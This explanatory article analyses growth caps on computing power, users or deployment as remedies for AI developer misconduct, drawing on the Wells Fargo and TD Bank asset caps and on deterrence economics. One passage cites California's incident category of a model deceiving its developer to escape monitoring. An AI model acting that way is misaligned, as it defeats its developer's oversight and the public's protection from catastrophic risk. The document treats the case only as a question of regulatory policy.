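# Caps on scale and deployment as remedies for AI developer misconduct

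## What a growth cap is, and how it differs from a fine, a ban or a threshold

A growth cap is an order that forbids one named firm to exceed a set size until it meets stated conditions. Two bank regulators in the United States have imposed such orders on large banks whose internal controls had failed. The Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its end-of-2017 size from 2018 to 2025, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) has capped the size of TD Bank's American subsidiaries since 2024. A similar order against an AI developer would limit its computing power, its number of users or the range of uses for its models.

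Suppose a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) has a legal duty to report serious safety incidents, and a regulator discovers it has concealed several. The regulator can fine the company, which then pays and keeps growing. It can make the company withdraw its model, which also cuts off every customer who used the model properly. Or it can let the company keep its present customers and computers but forbid it to add more of either until it has fixed its reporting and shown that the fix lasts. Bank regulators use the term "remediation" for both making the fix and showing that it lasts.

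### The parts of a growth cap

The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018) against Wells Fargo is a consent order, a binding order that a firm accepts without a contested hearing. It contains all the parts a growth cap needs, most of them in a single paragraph.

| Part | What the regulator has to settle | Wells Fargo, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which breach, or pattern of breaches, allows a cap | Weak risk management that the bank had "yet to correct fully" |
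| Quantity measured | What counts as size | Total consolidated assets, averaged over two consecutive quarters |
| Level | Where the ceiling stands | Total consolidated assets on December 31, 2017 |
| Units covered | Which companies in the group count | The holding company and all the subsidiaries in its consolidated accounts |
| Exemptions | What growth the regulator will still permit | Any growth that the Federal Reserve approves in writing beforehand |
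| Release condition | What the firm must do, and who confirms it | Acceptable plans, their adoption, one satisfactory independent review, and written notice from the regulator |
| Non-compliance | What follows if the firm stalls | Further restrictions, which the order leaves open |

Small choices in these rows matter. The Federal Reserve averaged Wells Fargo's assets over two quarters, so a brief rise in deposits would not by itself have breached the cap. The order required two independent reviews, the second on whether the bank's improvements would last, but only the first was needed to lift the cap. This is partly why the order remained in force after the cap was lifted. The Federal Reserve ended the order only in March 2026, as InvestmentNews reported in *Wells Fargo shakes off last Fed consent order after decade-long regulatory cleanup* (2026).

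The OCC set some terms differently for TD Bank. According to American Banker's *TD Bank settlement shows that asset caps are here to stay*, the OCC capped two subsidiary banks, with roughly $434 billion in assets between them, but not the parent group. It also specified in advance that the subsidiaries may have to shrink by up to 7% a year if they don't comply. Neither cap had an end date. David Zaring, a law professor at the Wharton School, told American Banker that he would prefer a cap that expires unless the regulator renews it, since an open-ended one gives the regulator great power with little accountability. He conceded that being open-ended also makes the cap an effective way to force a bank to act.

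### Neighbouring remedies

A fine penalizes a firm for a past breach without limiting its growth. In the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, *Article 101* sets the maximum fine for developers of general-purpose AI models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a far lower maximum for large frontier developers, at $1 million per violation. *Leading AI companies*, by the research group Epoch AI, put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every thirteen minutes. Regulators can combine a fine with a cap, as they did with TD Bank, which agreed to pay more than $3 billion in the same settlement that capped its growth.

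Georgetown Law's *Remedies for Tech-Related Harms Chapter 1* distinguishes bans on a product, bans on a practice, and orders that bar a company or its executives from a whole sector. The closest equivalent in AI law is the power described in the European Commission's *Article 93*, under which the Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Its enforcement powers over the most advanced models date from August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that Anthropic has asked for governments to have that authority, along with fines tied to global revenue. A cap is milder for existing customers than any of these. When the Federal Reserve announced the Wells Fargo order in *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), it stressed that the bank could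 continue taking deposits and making consumer loans.

Courts and regulators have also begun to order firms to destroy both the data they wrongfully obtained or used and the machine-learning models they built with it (Wilf-Townsend, 2025, *The Deletion Remedy*). Such an order removes one product of the wrong but doesn't limit what the firm builds next. A break-up changes the firm permanently. AT&T gave up its local telephone companies in 1984 and could not have regained them through good conduct. An industry-wide pause would apply to careful and careless developers alike. An open letter in March 2023 called for such a pause, a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

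A growth cap is most likely to be confused with a threshold, because both attach legal consequences to a number. A threshold is a size that lawmakers set in advance for all firms, above which extra duties apply. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and its developer then takes on further obligations. A developer does nothing wrong by crossing the threshold and may exceed it by any amount.

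A threshold can still slow growth. American banks face extra supervision or stricter standards at $10 billion, $100 billion and $250 billion in assets. ICLE's *Regulatory Tripwires*, a white paper from a research centre critical of such thresholds, reports that banks near one hold back growth or merge to spread the costs. It cites an estimate that crossing the $10 billion threshold costs a bank about 0.41% of its annual profits. A bank can accept that cost and keep growing, whereas under a cap it would need the regulator's consent to grow past the limit.

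### Banks: assets, deposits and supervisors

A bank's assets are what it owns or has a claim to, chiefly its loans. Its liabilities are what it owes, chiefly its customers' deposits. The textbook chapter *Unit 6 The financial sector*, from CORE Econ, explains the link to profit with an imaginary bank that deals in grain. The bank starts with 10 units in its strongroom, takes a deposit of 50 from one customer and lends 50 to another. It now has assets of 60, liabilities of 50 and a net worth of 10, as before. If it pays 6% on the deposit and charges 10% on the loan, it earns 2 units. In general:

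profit ≈ (interest rate on loans − interest rate on deposits) × total lending

Growth in assets is therefore mostly growth in business. A bank under an asset cap (a growth cap measured by total consolidated assets) can still widen the gap between the two rates, cut its costs or earn more in fees, but it cannot expand its basic business much. The cap also limits deposits. If the customer in the example instead deposits 53 units and the bank lends only 48, the bank's assets still rise by 53, because the 5 units it keeps are also an asset. A capped bank that accepts new deposits moves towards its ceiling whether or not it lends them out, unless it uses the money to pay off other debts.

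Bank supervision is separate from writing rules for banks. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (2017) explains that supervisors monitor individual firms for breaches and unsafe practices and see that the firms correct them. The San Francisco Fed notes that examiners require corrective action when a bank manages its risks badly, but do not run the bank. According to the Atlanta Fed's *Understanding the Fed* (2025), examiners review documents, interview managers, set out the faults they find in a confidential report, and then follow up on the bank's corrections. Examiners may visit small banks every 12 to 18 months. Some large banks may have examiners on site all the time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Bank Regulation*.

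An asset cap depends on bank supervision both before it is imposed and before it is lifted. Supervisors must find a fault and tell the bank about it before they can accuse the bank of failing to correct it, and years later they must judge whether the correction works. The level of supervision in American banking can also change. Smith and Cowley (2025), in *The Fed Is Cutting Bank Oversight. Critics See Risks*, reported that the Federal Reserve was reducing its supervisory staff and easing its oversight.

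### AI developers: compute, users and release

AI developers have no single measure equivalent to a bank's total assets. The possible measure most familiar to lawmakers is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The European Commission's *Recital 111* treats it as an approximation of what a model can do, and counts the compute used for initial training on large bodies of data, generating artificial training data and later fine-tuning.

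Epoch AI found that final training runs took only a small share of what OpenAI and the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax spent on compute for research and development. Developers also use compute for inference, which means running trained models for customers or inside the company. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference. A cap on only the size of training runs would leave most of this spending free to grow.

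A cap on an AI developer also raises the question of which units it covers. Many developers rent their computers, and others, such as Google DeepMind, use a parent company's, so the compute a developer uses differs from the compute it owns, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) points out. Much AI regulation attaches duties to particular models, whereas a growth cap binds a company. It fits more easily with the entity-based regulation that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) has proposed, under which a developer could become subject to the rules because of its total yearly spending on AI research or on compute.

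User numbers are closer to what the public would recognise as size. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in November 2026, 200 million more than two months earlier, according to Big Technology's *OpenAI* (2026). At that pace, freezing the number would keep out about 100 million people a month. Compute spending is growing even faster, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, by Epoch AI's figures. If a regulator froze the compute spending of a company growing fourfold a year, after one year the company would be spending a quarter of what it otherwise would have. A growth cap is therefore much harsher for such a company than for a mature bank.

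A regulator could instead limit the scope of deployment, meaning who may use a model, where, for which tasks and with which powers to act. Developers often release a model in stages, first to their own staff, then to selected testers or customers, then to the public, and an order could hold a model at one of these stages. The order's effect would depend heavily on how it defined deployment. California's statute defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party, so a cap that used this definition would leave the developer free to use its strongest model for its own research. The California Legislature dealt with such internal use separately, by requiring large developers to summarize for the state the catastrophic risks they find in it.

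### What counts as misconduct

For the purposes of a growth cap, misconduct means breaking a legal duty, misreporting to a regulator or failing to correct a known fault. The European and Californian statutes already penalise the first two. The European Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, supplies misleading information, ignores a measure the Commission has requested or refuses access to a model for evaluation. In California, a large developer is liable if it fails to publish a required document or report an incident, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or departs from its own published safety framework. A false statement about catastrophic risk is not an offence if the mistake was honest and reasonable.

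Bank regulators have stressed failure to correct a known fault as the ground for a growth cap. Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, said in 2023 that the agency would consider growth restrictions when a bank had notice of deficiencies and they "don't get remediated on time or new things break". The OCC later wrote that TD Bank had "repeatedly failed to take appropriate and timely corrective action". This ground suits a cap better than the others do because the cap can be lifted once the firm has corrected the fault. A developer that misled a regulator once, but has since corrected the record and fixed the process behind the error, has little left to remedy, so a fine seems more appropriate. Outsiders can hardly check whether this ground is met, however, because supervisory warnings to banks are confidential. Zaring complained to American Banker that the public had to take the history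 on faith in the TD case.

A growth cap would be hard to justify after an accident that involved no breach. California's list of "critical safety incidents" includes a model deceiving its own developer to escape monitoring, where this materially raises the risk of catastrophe. That could happen to a developer that had met all its duties. The statute requires the developer to report the incident within 15 days, and penalises it for failing to report, not for the incident itself. If the regulator imposed a cap anyway, it would struggle to write a condition for lifting it, because the firm would have no failing to correct. Other developers would also learn that reporting candidly can lead to limits on their growth. The regulator may still have to act fast, and under Article 93 the Commission can request safeguards when an evaluation raises serious concern about systemic risk, whoever is at fault.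 Such a measure is justified by the danger, so it should last as long as the danger does. If the inquiry then shows that the developer had ignored its own safety framework, the regulator can begin to make a case for a cap based on that breach.

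## The economic case for limiting growth instead of fining

In the economics of law enforcement a fine is the default penalty, and anyone who prefers another has to show why a fine would not do. The standard account comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an economist's paper that first appeared in 1968. He assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from doing so than from any other use of their time and money. For a firm that is indifferent to risk, this means that it offends when

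G > p × F

where G is the gain from the breach, p is the probability that the authorities catch and punish it, and F is the penalty. Coffee (1981), in *No Soul to Damn*, an article on the punishment of corporations, gives an example. If a firm stands to gain $1 million and has a 25% chance of being caught, the penalty must reach $4 million just to cancel the gain.

Becker wanted fines used "whenever feasible" because they waste little. A fine moves money from the offender to the public, whereas imprisonment uses up guards' labor, buildings and the prisoner's time. He expressed this difference with a coefficient, b, which is the cost to society for each dollar a punishment costs the offender. It is about zero for fines and above one for most other punishments.

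Becker's reasoning extends to growth caps, though he did not discuss them. A capped firm loses profit that no treasury collects, and the customers it turns away lose the value of its service. If they can find an equally good competitor, much of the firm's loss becomes the competitor's gain, and b, the ratio of society's loss to the firm's, is small. Otherwise, b may well exceed one. In both cases, a cap starts at a disadvantage to a fine.

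### Why fines fall short for large, fast-growing firms

Becker accepted that fines are not enough when the harm exceeds what the offender can pay. Coffee called the corporate version of this problem the "deterrence trap". Suppose a firm worth $10 million could gain $1 million from a crime with an 8% chance of detection. Deterring the crime would require a fine of $12.5 million, which is more than the firm has, and courts cannot imprison a company instead.

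The largest AI developers could pay larger fines than the law allows. If a breach has a 25% chance of being detected, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation deters only breaches worth less than $250,000. The European maximum of 3% of turnover is far higher for these developers, but it can also be too low when the breach improves a developer's market position. Suppose a developer's revenue doubles every year, and skipping a safety evaluation lets it reach each level of revenue one month sooner. It then takes in about 6% more over the following year. At the same 25% chance of detection, the expected fine is 0.75% of turnover, so the breach is profitable if more than about an eighth of the extra revenue is profit. Any customers who stay for later years add to the gain.

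The chance of detection may be much lower than 25%. Coffee argued that most corporate offences are easy to hide, because the victims often don't know that anyone has harmed them. Price-fixing is an exception, since it takes several firms and many employees, any of whom may talk. Safety violations usually stay inside one firm and depend on judgement, so the staff involved may not think of them as illegal. An AI developer that plays down an incident or cuts short an evaluation closely fits this description.

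Fines also tend to miss the people who made the decision. Coffee observed that severe penalties pass through the company to shareholders who had no part in the offence, and he recommended prosecuting individuals as well as firms. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection and competition agency, settled with Facebook for $5 billion over breaches of an earlier privacy order. Rohit Chopra, a commissioner who had voted against the settlement, criticised it again in his 2022 lecture *Reining in Repeat Offenders*, when he was head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. He said that Facebook did not have to change its business in any material way, that its top executives received immunity, and that its share price rose on the news. The rise suggests only that investors had expected something worse, and doesn't establish that the breaches had earned Facebook more than $5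 billion.

A regulator cannot impose a cap or a fine until it has found misconduct, so poor detection weakens both equally. If caps have an advantage, it is in getting a firm to correct a fault the regulator already knows about.

### A cost that runs until the firm fixes the fault

Once a firm has paid a one-off fine, the money is gone whether the firm repairs its controls quickly or slowly. A cap costs the firm something every month until the regulator lifts it. Let c be the profit that the firm loses each month under the cap, e its monthly spending on remediation, and T(e) the number of months that remediation takes at that level of spending. The firm then chooses e to minimise

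(c + e) × T(e)

More spending raises the monthly bill but brings the end nearer. To see the result in numbers, suppose that remediation needs $300 million of work, followed by 12 months in which the firm must keep paying its remediation staff while it proves that the correction holds. With e in millions of dollars,

T(e) = 12 + 300/e

Under this assumption, the cheapest level of effort is 5 × √c. Suppose also that the regulator treats any effort below $10 million a month as a refusal to comply. All these figures are invented.

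| Penalty | Monthly effort ($m) | Months to finish | Spent on remediation ($m) | Fine or lost profit ($m) | Total cost ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off fine of $1,800m | 10 | 42 | 420 | 1,800 | 2,220 |
| Daily fine adding up to $100m a month | 50 | 18 | 900 | 1,800 | 2,700 |
| Cap costing $100m a month | 50 | 18 | 900 | 1,800 | 2,700 |

The one-off fine costs the firm as much as the cap does, but under the fine the firm takes two years longer to correct the fault. Doubling the fine would not speed up the correction. Under the cap, the firm works faster because correcting the fault slowly, at $10 million a month, would cost it $4,620 million in total.

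Because the firm's effort rises with the square root of the cap's monthly cost, a cap that cost four times as much, $400 million a month, would only double that effort. The firm would still need 15 months, and its total cost would rise to $7,500 million. If the cap cost only $25 million a month, the firm would finish in 24 months at a total cost of $1,200 million. A mild cap thus achieves most of what a severe one does, at least where much of the time goes into proving the correction rather than making it.

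In practice c isn't constant, because a cap costs almost nothing on its first day and more each month as the firm falls further behind the size it would have reached. If the lost profit starts at zero and rises by $10 million every month, a firm that looks ahead will spend about $65 million a month and finish in under 17 months. A firm that looks only at this month's loss, or expects the regulator to relent soon, will start too slowly.

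CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017), a Columbia Law School site, published an argument that the costs of forced reform are investments in the corporation, which law-abiding companies also bear. On this view, the firm's lost profit is a penalty, but the $900 million it spends on remediation is not. InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo asset cap has hit bank hard* (2020) reported a rough estimate that the cap had cost Wells Fargo $4 billion in profits by August 2020. Some of the banking executives and advisers quoted there said that, unlike a fine, the cap reduced earnings indefinitely and drew attention to the problem every quarter.

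A cap may also affect managers more than a fine does. Kress (2019), in *Solving Banking's "Too Big To Manage" Problem*, notes that bank executives earn more at larger institutions and often want to build empires. Unlike a fine, a cap blocks those ambitions until the managers fix the problem. But a cap still harms shareholders and others. David Zaring, the law professor who called for caps that expire, told American Banker that a cap hurts "a bunch of people who didn't have much to do with the misconduct".

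### Holding a badly controlled firm at its present size

The argument so far assumes that the firm could correct the fault if it tried harder, but some firms may have grown too large for their managers to do so. Kress calls a bank "too big to manage" when its size prevents executives, directors and shareholders from overseeing it effectively. He draws on an old idea in organisation theory called "loss of control", in which subordinates carry out only part of what their superiors want and pass only part of what they know back up. The losses compound with each layer of management. If nine-tenths of a message survives each layer, about two-thirds gets through four layers and just over half gets through six.

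Wells Fargo is one of Kress's examples. During the 2008 financial crisis it bought Wachovia, a bank nearly 50% larger than itself, and its controls were not equipped for the combined company. In *Detecting, Preventing, and Addressing Too Big To Manage* (2023), the speech that set out the OCC's policy on growth restrictions, Michael Hsu described how size can also hide a problem from senior managers. He pointed out that banks often judge a problem's importance by percentages, so if a bank doubles in size, a fault that affects the same number of customers looks half as important.

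It follows that a firm that cannot control its operations at their present size should not get bigger. Hsu said a growth restriction could encourage a bank to act and, separately, "serve as a compensating control" until it had. A compensating control is a substitute safeguard that limits the damage while the proper one is not working.

This argument holds even if the cap deters nobody and doesn't speed up remediation. A hypothetical AI developer has 100 million users and a fault in its safety processes that harms one user in 10,000 each year. The developer takes three years to correct it, with or without a cap. If the regulator holds the number of users steady, the fault harms 30,000 people. If the number instead doubles at the start of the second and third years, the fault harms 70,000, so the cap prevents 40,000 injuries.

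*Incapacitating Criminal Corporations* (Thomas, 2019) gives this reasoning a basis in legal theory. Lawyers have long accepted incapacitation, or removing an offender's ability to do harm, as a reason to imprison people, but have thought it irrelevant to companies because nobody can lock a company up. Thomas argues that it should also be a core justification for punishing companies, and that clear prohibitions are easier to monitor than the elaborate internal reforms courts and prosecutors have tended to demand.

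In the user example, the 40,000 are safe only if the people whom the developer turns away do without the service or find a safer one. If they go to an equally careless competitor, that competitor harms them instead. The cap also does nothing for the first 30,000, so if the injuries are grave, the regulator should withdraw the product. And a limit on users contains only harm that grows with the number of users, so it would do little about a developer that trains ever more capable models and fails to secure them against theft.

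Kress calls a fixed size limit for all banks "crude", because a $2 trillion bank that only takes deposits and makes consumer loans may be easier to run than a $250 billion conglomerate dealing in complicated derivatives. He would instead have regulators force a financial conglomerate to give up its non-banking businesses once it has failed basic standards of capital or management for more than two years. His criticism applies less to a growth cap, which binds only a firm that has already shown poor control. But it counts against measuring only total size, since a capped bank could stay under its ceiling and still become harder to manage by swapping simple loans for complex trades.

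Under Hsu's policy, a growth cap is partly a way to find out whether a firm is unwilling or unable to correct its faults. An unwilling firm should respond to a cost that grows for as long as the cap lasts. If a capped firm still makes no progress, the regulator has strong evidence that it cannot manage itself, and Hsu's next step is to make it sell or close businesses. In the model, T(e) barely falls however much such a firm spends, so keeping the cap in place would add to its losses for years without bringing the correction any closer.

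### Daily fines, and firms that are not growing

In the table above, a daily fine of the right size produces exactly the same effort as a cap. It also wastes less, because the $1,800 million that would be lost profit under a cap goes to the treasury instead. If the only aim is quick remediation, Becker's preference for fines still seems right.

One reply is that lawmakers would have to choose the amount of the fine, and might choose badly. A moderate error wouldn't matter much, since the firm would still finish remediation in 24 months if the daily fine were a quarter of the rate in the table. A large error would matter, because in the example any fine below $4 million a month would leave the firm at its minimum effort, and a statutory maximum that suits small companies could easily be lower than that. A cap needs no such estimate, since its cost to the firm rises automatically with the growth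 the firm forgoes. But that cost isn't necessarily related to the harm the firm did, so two developers that commit the same breach could lose very different amounts.

Caps and daily fines also pose different risks to a firm's survival. A cap alone is unlikely to make a mature company fail, because it leaves the existing business intact rather than taking money the company already has, as a fine does. However, a cap could be more likely than a fine to ruin a developer that has signed contracts for computing power in the expectation of rapid growth.

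The better reply comes from the control argument. A firm that pays a daily fine can still grow, and it will if a month's growth is worth more than a month's fines. In the 100-million-user example, the daily fine might shorten the three years but would not stop the number of users from doubling in the meantime. The case for a cap therefore depends on showing that growth would spread the harm. Where it would not, a daily fine with a high enough maximum is the better remedy.

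If a firm isn't growing, c is zero, and a cap gives it no more reason to comply quickly than a one-off fine would. A regulator could respond by making the firm shrink. TD Bank's order lets the OCC do this to the capped subsidiaries, which at the maximum rate would have to give up about $30 billion of assets in the first year. A regulator could also add a daily fine to the cap. Under the control argument, a firm that stays the same size on its own doesn't need to be capped until it starts growing again.

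### Concealment and box-ticking

Heavier penalties give firms more reason to hide misconduct. Becker noted that offenders with more to lose from a conviction have reason to spend more on planning, lawyers, appeals and even bribes. Suppose a firm expects a cap to cost it $1.8 billion in profit, and keeping an incident quiet would reduce the chance of a cap from 50% to 30%. Keeping quiet is then worth $360 million to the firm. A fine of the same size would create the same incentive, so the problem applies to any severe penalty, but supporters of caps want them because they are severe.

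Reserving caps for firms that fail to correct a known fault, as Hsu's policy does, reduces the temptation to hide problems. A bank first receives a confidential notice, then usually a public consent order, perhaps with a fine, and faces a growth restriction only if it still hasn't fixed the problem. A firm that reports a problem early therefore gains time to correct it, while one that hides the problem risks starting with a harsher penalty. This works only if firms know that the regulator is patient with those that come forward.

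It works less well once a cap is in force, because any new fault may prolong the cap. Todd Baker, a consultant and senior fellow at Columbia University, told American Banker that the order against Wells Fargo had put the bank "under a supervisory microscope", which uncovered further deficiencies and extended the cap. A capped firm that has seen this happen has good reason to tell its examiners as little as it can. A regulator could weaken that incentive by listing at the outset the faults the firm must correct before the cap is lifted, and dealing with later discoveries separately unless they show that the original correction has failed. It could also reward candour. Hsu suggested tracking how many problems supervisors find compared with how many a bank finds and corrects itself. A firm could improve that ratio by reporting many trivial problems, so examiners would also have to judge how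 serious the reported problems are.

A firm may also fix only what the examiner checks and leave the underlying fault in place. In the model, T(e) is the time the firm takes to satisfy the regulator, which may differ from the time it takes to become safe. If the firm can produce policies, committees and training records faster than it can change how people work, a costly cap will lead it to finish the paperwork sooner. Hsu warned banks against a "checklist or project management mindset" for similar reasons.

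Chopra recommended caps on size or growth partly to avoid this problem. In the CFPB lecture he said that committees, compliance units and paperwork cost much more to monitor than "bright-line structural remedies". He is right about the cap itself, which a regulator can check against a single figure. But someone still has to decide when to lift it, and that decision involves the same judgements about committees and compliance units that he wanted to avoid. Thomas's preference for simple prohibitions has the same difficulty, since a prohibition that ends when the firm has reformed depends on a reliable test of reform.

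Regulators can make that test harder to game by examining results as well as documents. An examiner could submit test incidents without warning and see whether they reach the people who are supposed to report them. Regulators can also require the correction to work for longer before they lift the cap, which makes a show of compliance harder to keep up. But in the worked example, lengthening the proving period from 12 months to 18 raises the firm's total cost from $2,700 million to about $3,570 million, whether or not the firm is honest.

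## What the bank orders required

Regulators could impose both caps under their general enforcement powers, without a special law about size. Section 8(b) of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act (12 U.S.C. 1818(b)) allows a regulator to order a bank to stop breaking the law or engaging in an "unsafe or unsound practice", and to put right the consequences. According to the OCC's *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026), the manual its examiners follow, such an order can require a bank to compensate customers, sell assets, cancel contracts or hire qualified staff. It can also restrict the growth of the bank's assets.

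### The general power and the automatic limits

A bank that refuses to sign an order is entitled to a notice of the charges, a hearing before an administrative law judge and a decision by the head of the OCC, which it can challenge in a federal appeals court. Wells Fargo and TD Bank both signed, giving up the hearing and any right to challenge the order in court, so it is unclear how a court would treat a contested cap on a large bank. If waiting for the hearing would probably weaken the bank or harm its depositors, the OCC can issue a temporary order that takes effect at once, and the bank has ten days to challenge it in court.

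Once an order is final, the regulator can enforce it through a federal court and fine the bank for breaching it. Wilfully breaching an order, including one that imposes a cap, is also a ground for receivership, in which the government takes control of the bank and winds it up.

American law also automatically limits the growth of banks that are short of capital, under a scheme called prompt corrective action. A bank's capital is roughly its net worth, and it absorbs the bank's losses. Once an undercapitalised bank has notice of its status, it faces limits on asset growth, acquisitions, new branches and new lines of business, and it has 45 days to submit a plan for rebuilding its capital. If its capital falls further, the OCC can make the bank shrink. At the lowest capital level, the government must take the bank over within 90 days unless regulators agree to an extension.

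These limits require no finding of misconduct, and a bank can end them by raising its capital ratio, which the bank and its regulator can both calculate. There is no such ratio for the quality of a bank's management. Wells Fargo described its capital as strong in its *Form 10-Q* (2020), a quarterly report to investors, after more than two years under the cap. Limits based on capital would not have addressed its management faults, so the Federal Reserve had to rely on its general power and its own judgement.

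### Wells Fargo, February 2018

In its *Order to Cease and Desist Issued Upon Consent* (2018), the Federal Reserve found that Wells Fargo had emphasised sales and growth without building risk management to match its size. A limit on growth addressed this fault directly. *Implications of the Federal Reserve's Enforcement Action Against Wells Fargo* (2018), by the law firm Paul, Weiss, called the action unprecedented. Three Federal Reserve governors voted for it, and a fourth abstained, reportedly because he had an investment in the bank.

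Wells Fargo had 60 days to submit two plans. The first had to explain how the board of directors would keep the bank's strategy within its capacity to manage risk, hold senior managers to account and make pay consistent with those aims. The second covered compliance and operational risk (the risk of loss from failures in staff, systems or procedures). It had to provide for testing the bank's controls and reviewing how the bank compensated customers it had harmed. Once the San Francisco Fed approved a plan, Wells Fargo had ten days to adopt it and could not change it without permission.

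Wells Fargo had to carry out the plans and then have outside experts acceptable to the San Francisco Fed review the results by September 30, 2018. On that timetable, the cap could have ended in about eight months, but it lasted more than seven years. The San Francisco Fed could extend Wells Fargo's deadlines as it saw fit, and the order set no deadline for the regulator's own decision.

The order also left the regulator to decide what counted as good enough. Wells Fargo needed "acceptable" plans and a review completed to the San Francisco Fed's "satisfaction", but the order set no target for customer complaints, control failures or any other result. This avoided giving the bank a target it could meet only on paper, but left it unsure how much work would suffice. When the Federal Reserve (2025) announced that it was removing the cap, it cited both the outside review and its own assessment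 of the bank's governance and risk management.

Under the 2018 order, officials at the San Francisco Fed could have lifted Wells Fargo's asset cap with only the agreement of the director of supervision in Washington. But American Banker's *Fed eases Wells Fargo's asset cap to allow for more business lending* reported that Jerome Powell, the Federal Reserve's chair, had pledged a vote by the Board of Governors, whose members are presidential appointees. On the officials' recommendation, the Board itself issued the *Order Removing Growth Restriction in Cease and Desist Order* (2025).

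The regulator capped Wells Fargo's assets at their total on a single day, about $1.95 trillion, but measured compliance by the bank's average assets over two quarters. This let the bank go over the cap for short periods. The first test came on June 30, 2018, almost five months after the order. According to its 2020 filing, Wells Fargo had assets of $1.969 trillion on June 30, 2020, nearly $20 billion over the cap, but its average for the first half of that year was just under $1.95 trillion.

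### The exemption for emergency loans

In spring 2020, the cap began to affect people the regulator did not want to penalise. Under the Paycheck Protection Program, banks made government-guaranteed loans to small businesses hurt by the pandemic. Wells Fargo said the cap prevented it from lending more, according to Axios' *Fed temporarily lifts Wells Fargo's growth restrictions* (2020). The Federal Reserve (2020) pointed out that the cap limited only the bank's total size and did not forbid any type of activity, including this lending. Both statements were accurate, because a bank at its ceiling may make any loan it likes but has to give up something else to make room.

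The Federal Reserve's *Amendment of Consent Order* (2020) allowed Wells Fargo to exclude the program's loans when calculating its assets. It took effect twelve days after the President signed the law that created the program. The bank could later also exclude loans made under the Main Street Lending Program, a Federal Reserve scheme for small and medium-sized businesses.

In return, Wells Fargo had to give up its processing fees on the excluded loans, paying them within 45 days after the end of each quarter to the Treasury or to an approved non-profit that supported small businesses. Wells Fargo's *2Q20 Supplement* (2020) put the fees at about $400 million. For the Paycheck Protection loans, the amendment mentions only fees and similar payments, not interest, although American Banker described the bank as giving up all its profits from the extra lending. For the Main Street loans, the two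 sides agreed to settle the amount later, taking into account the credit risk that Wells Fargo kept.

This arrangement let small businesses borrow while removing much of Wells Fargo's gain from lending to them. The bank could still have benefited indirectly if emergency borrowers stayed on as customers. The exemption also required the regulator to judge which kinds of growth deserved special treatment. That judgment was easy for a program Congress had just created, but it would be harder if a capped firm argued that its ordinary customers were equally deserving.

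### TD Bank, October 2024

The case against TD Bank concerned money laundering. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2024) found that TD had processed hundreds of millions of dollars in transactions with clear signs of highly suspicious activity since at least 2020. It also found that TD had pursued growth without an adequate programme to prevent money laundering. TD neither admitted nor denied the findings. The OCC's *Fact Sheet* (2024) listed the cap alongside a $450 million penalty, the agency's share of the wider settlement.

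The order caps the combined assets of TD's two American banks at their total on September 30, 2024, about $434 billion, so TD can't make room by moving assets from one to the other. Its wording on how to measure assets differs slightly from the Wells Fargo order's, but the effects could be large. The Federal Reserve used averages for each whole quarter in the Wells Fargo order, while the OCC used the balance-sheet total, which banks report as of the last day of the quarter. Read literally, the TD order lets the bank exceed its ceiling between reporting dates if it shrinks again in time. It also makes a brief surge at the end of a quarter more likely to put the bank over its ceiling. Wells Fargo's totals at the end of March and June 2020 averaged $1.975 trillion, so under TD's formula it would have been more than $20 billion over its ceiling, before deducting any exempt loans.

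TD had 120 days to propose its own timetable for remediation, subject to the OCC's acceptance. If it misses the final deadline, the OCC may order it to cut its assets by up to 7%, and may do so again in each further year of non-compliance. Three maximum cuts would reduce assets of $434 billion to about $349 billion. TD would have 30 days to submit a plan for each cut and 60 days to carry it out once the OCC accepted it. A bank that had to sell $30 billion of assets so quickly might get poor prices for them, and would then lose money on the sales as well as the future business.

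The OCC also restricted what TD could do while under its asset cap. TD needs the OCC's consent to open a branch or enter a new market. The order also required consent for every new product or service until the OCC accepted the bank's improved procedures for assessing them, and after that only for those with a medium or high risk of money laundering. A cap on total assets alone would not have covered the risks from new branches, markets and products.

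The order also requires the directors of TD's American banks to certify in writing, at least 30 days before any dividend or share buyback, that remediation has enough money and staff. They must describe its progress and say where the money for the payment will come from. This gives the OCC a written claim to check, though the order does not require the agency to approve the dividend. An independent consultant must assess the whole anti-money-laundering programme and send the report to the OCC's examiner and the directors at the same time, which leaves managers less opportunity to soften its findings.

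| Part | Wells Fargo (Federal Reserve, 2018) | TD Bank (OCC, 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Weak risk management, not fully corrected | Breaches of money-laundering rules and reckless practices |
| Quantity measured | Average assets over two quarters | Average of two quarter-end totals, for two banks combined |
| Level | Total on December 31, 2017 | Total on September 30, 2024 |
| Units covered | Holding company and its consolidated subsidiaries | Two American banks and their subsidiaries |
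| Exemptions | Growth approved beforehand; emergency loans from April 2020 | Temporary suspension in "unusual circumstances at the Bank" |
| Release condition | Plans accepted and carried out, and one satisfactory outside review | Compliance with the whole order, verified by the OCC |
| Non-compliance | Further restrictions, not specified | Cuts of up to 7%, repeatable each year |
| Limits on activities | None | Consent for branches, markets and many new products |

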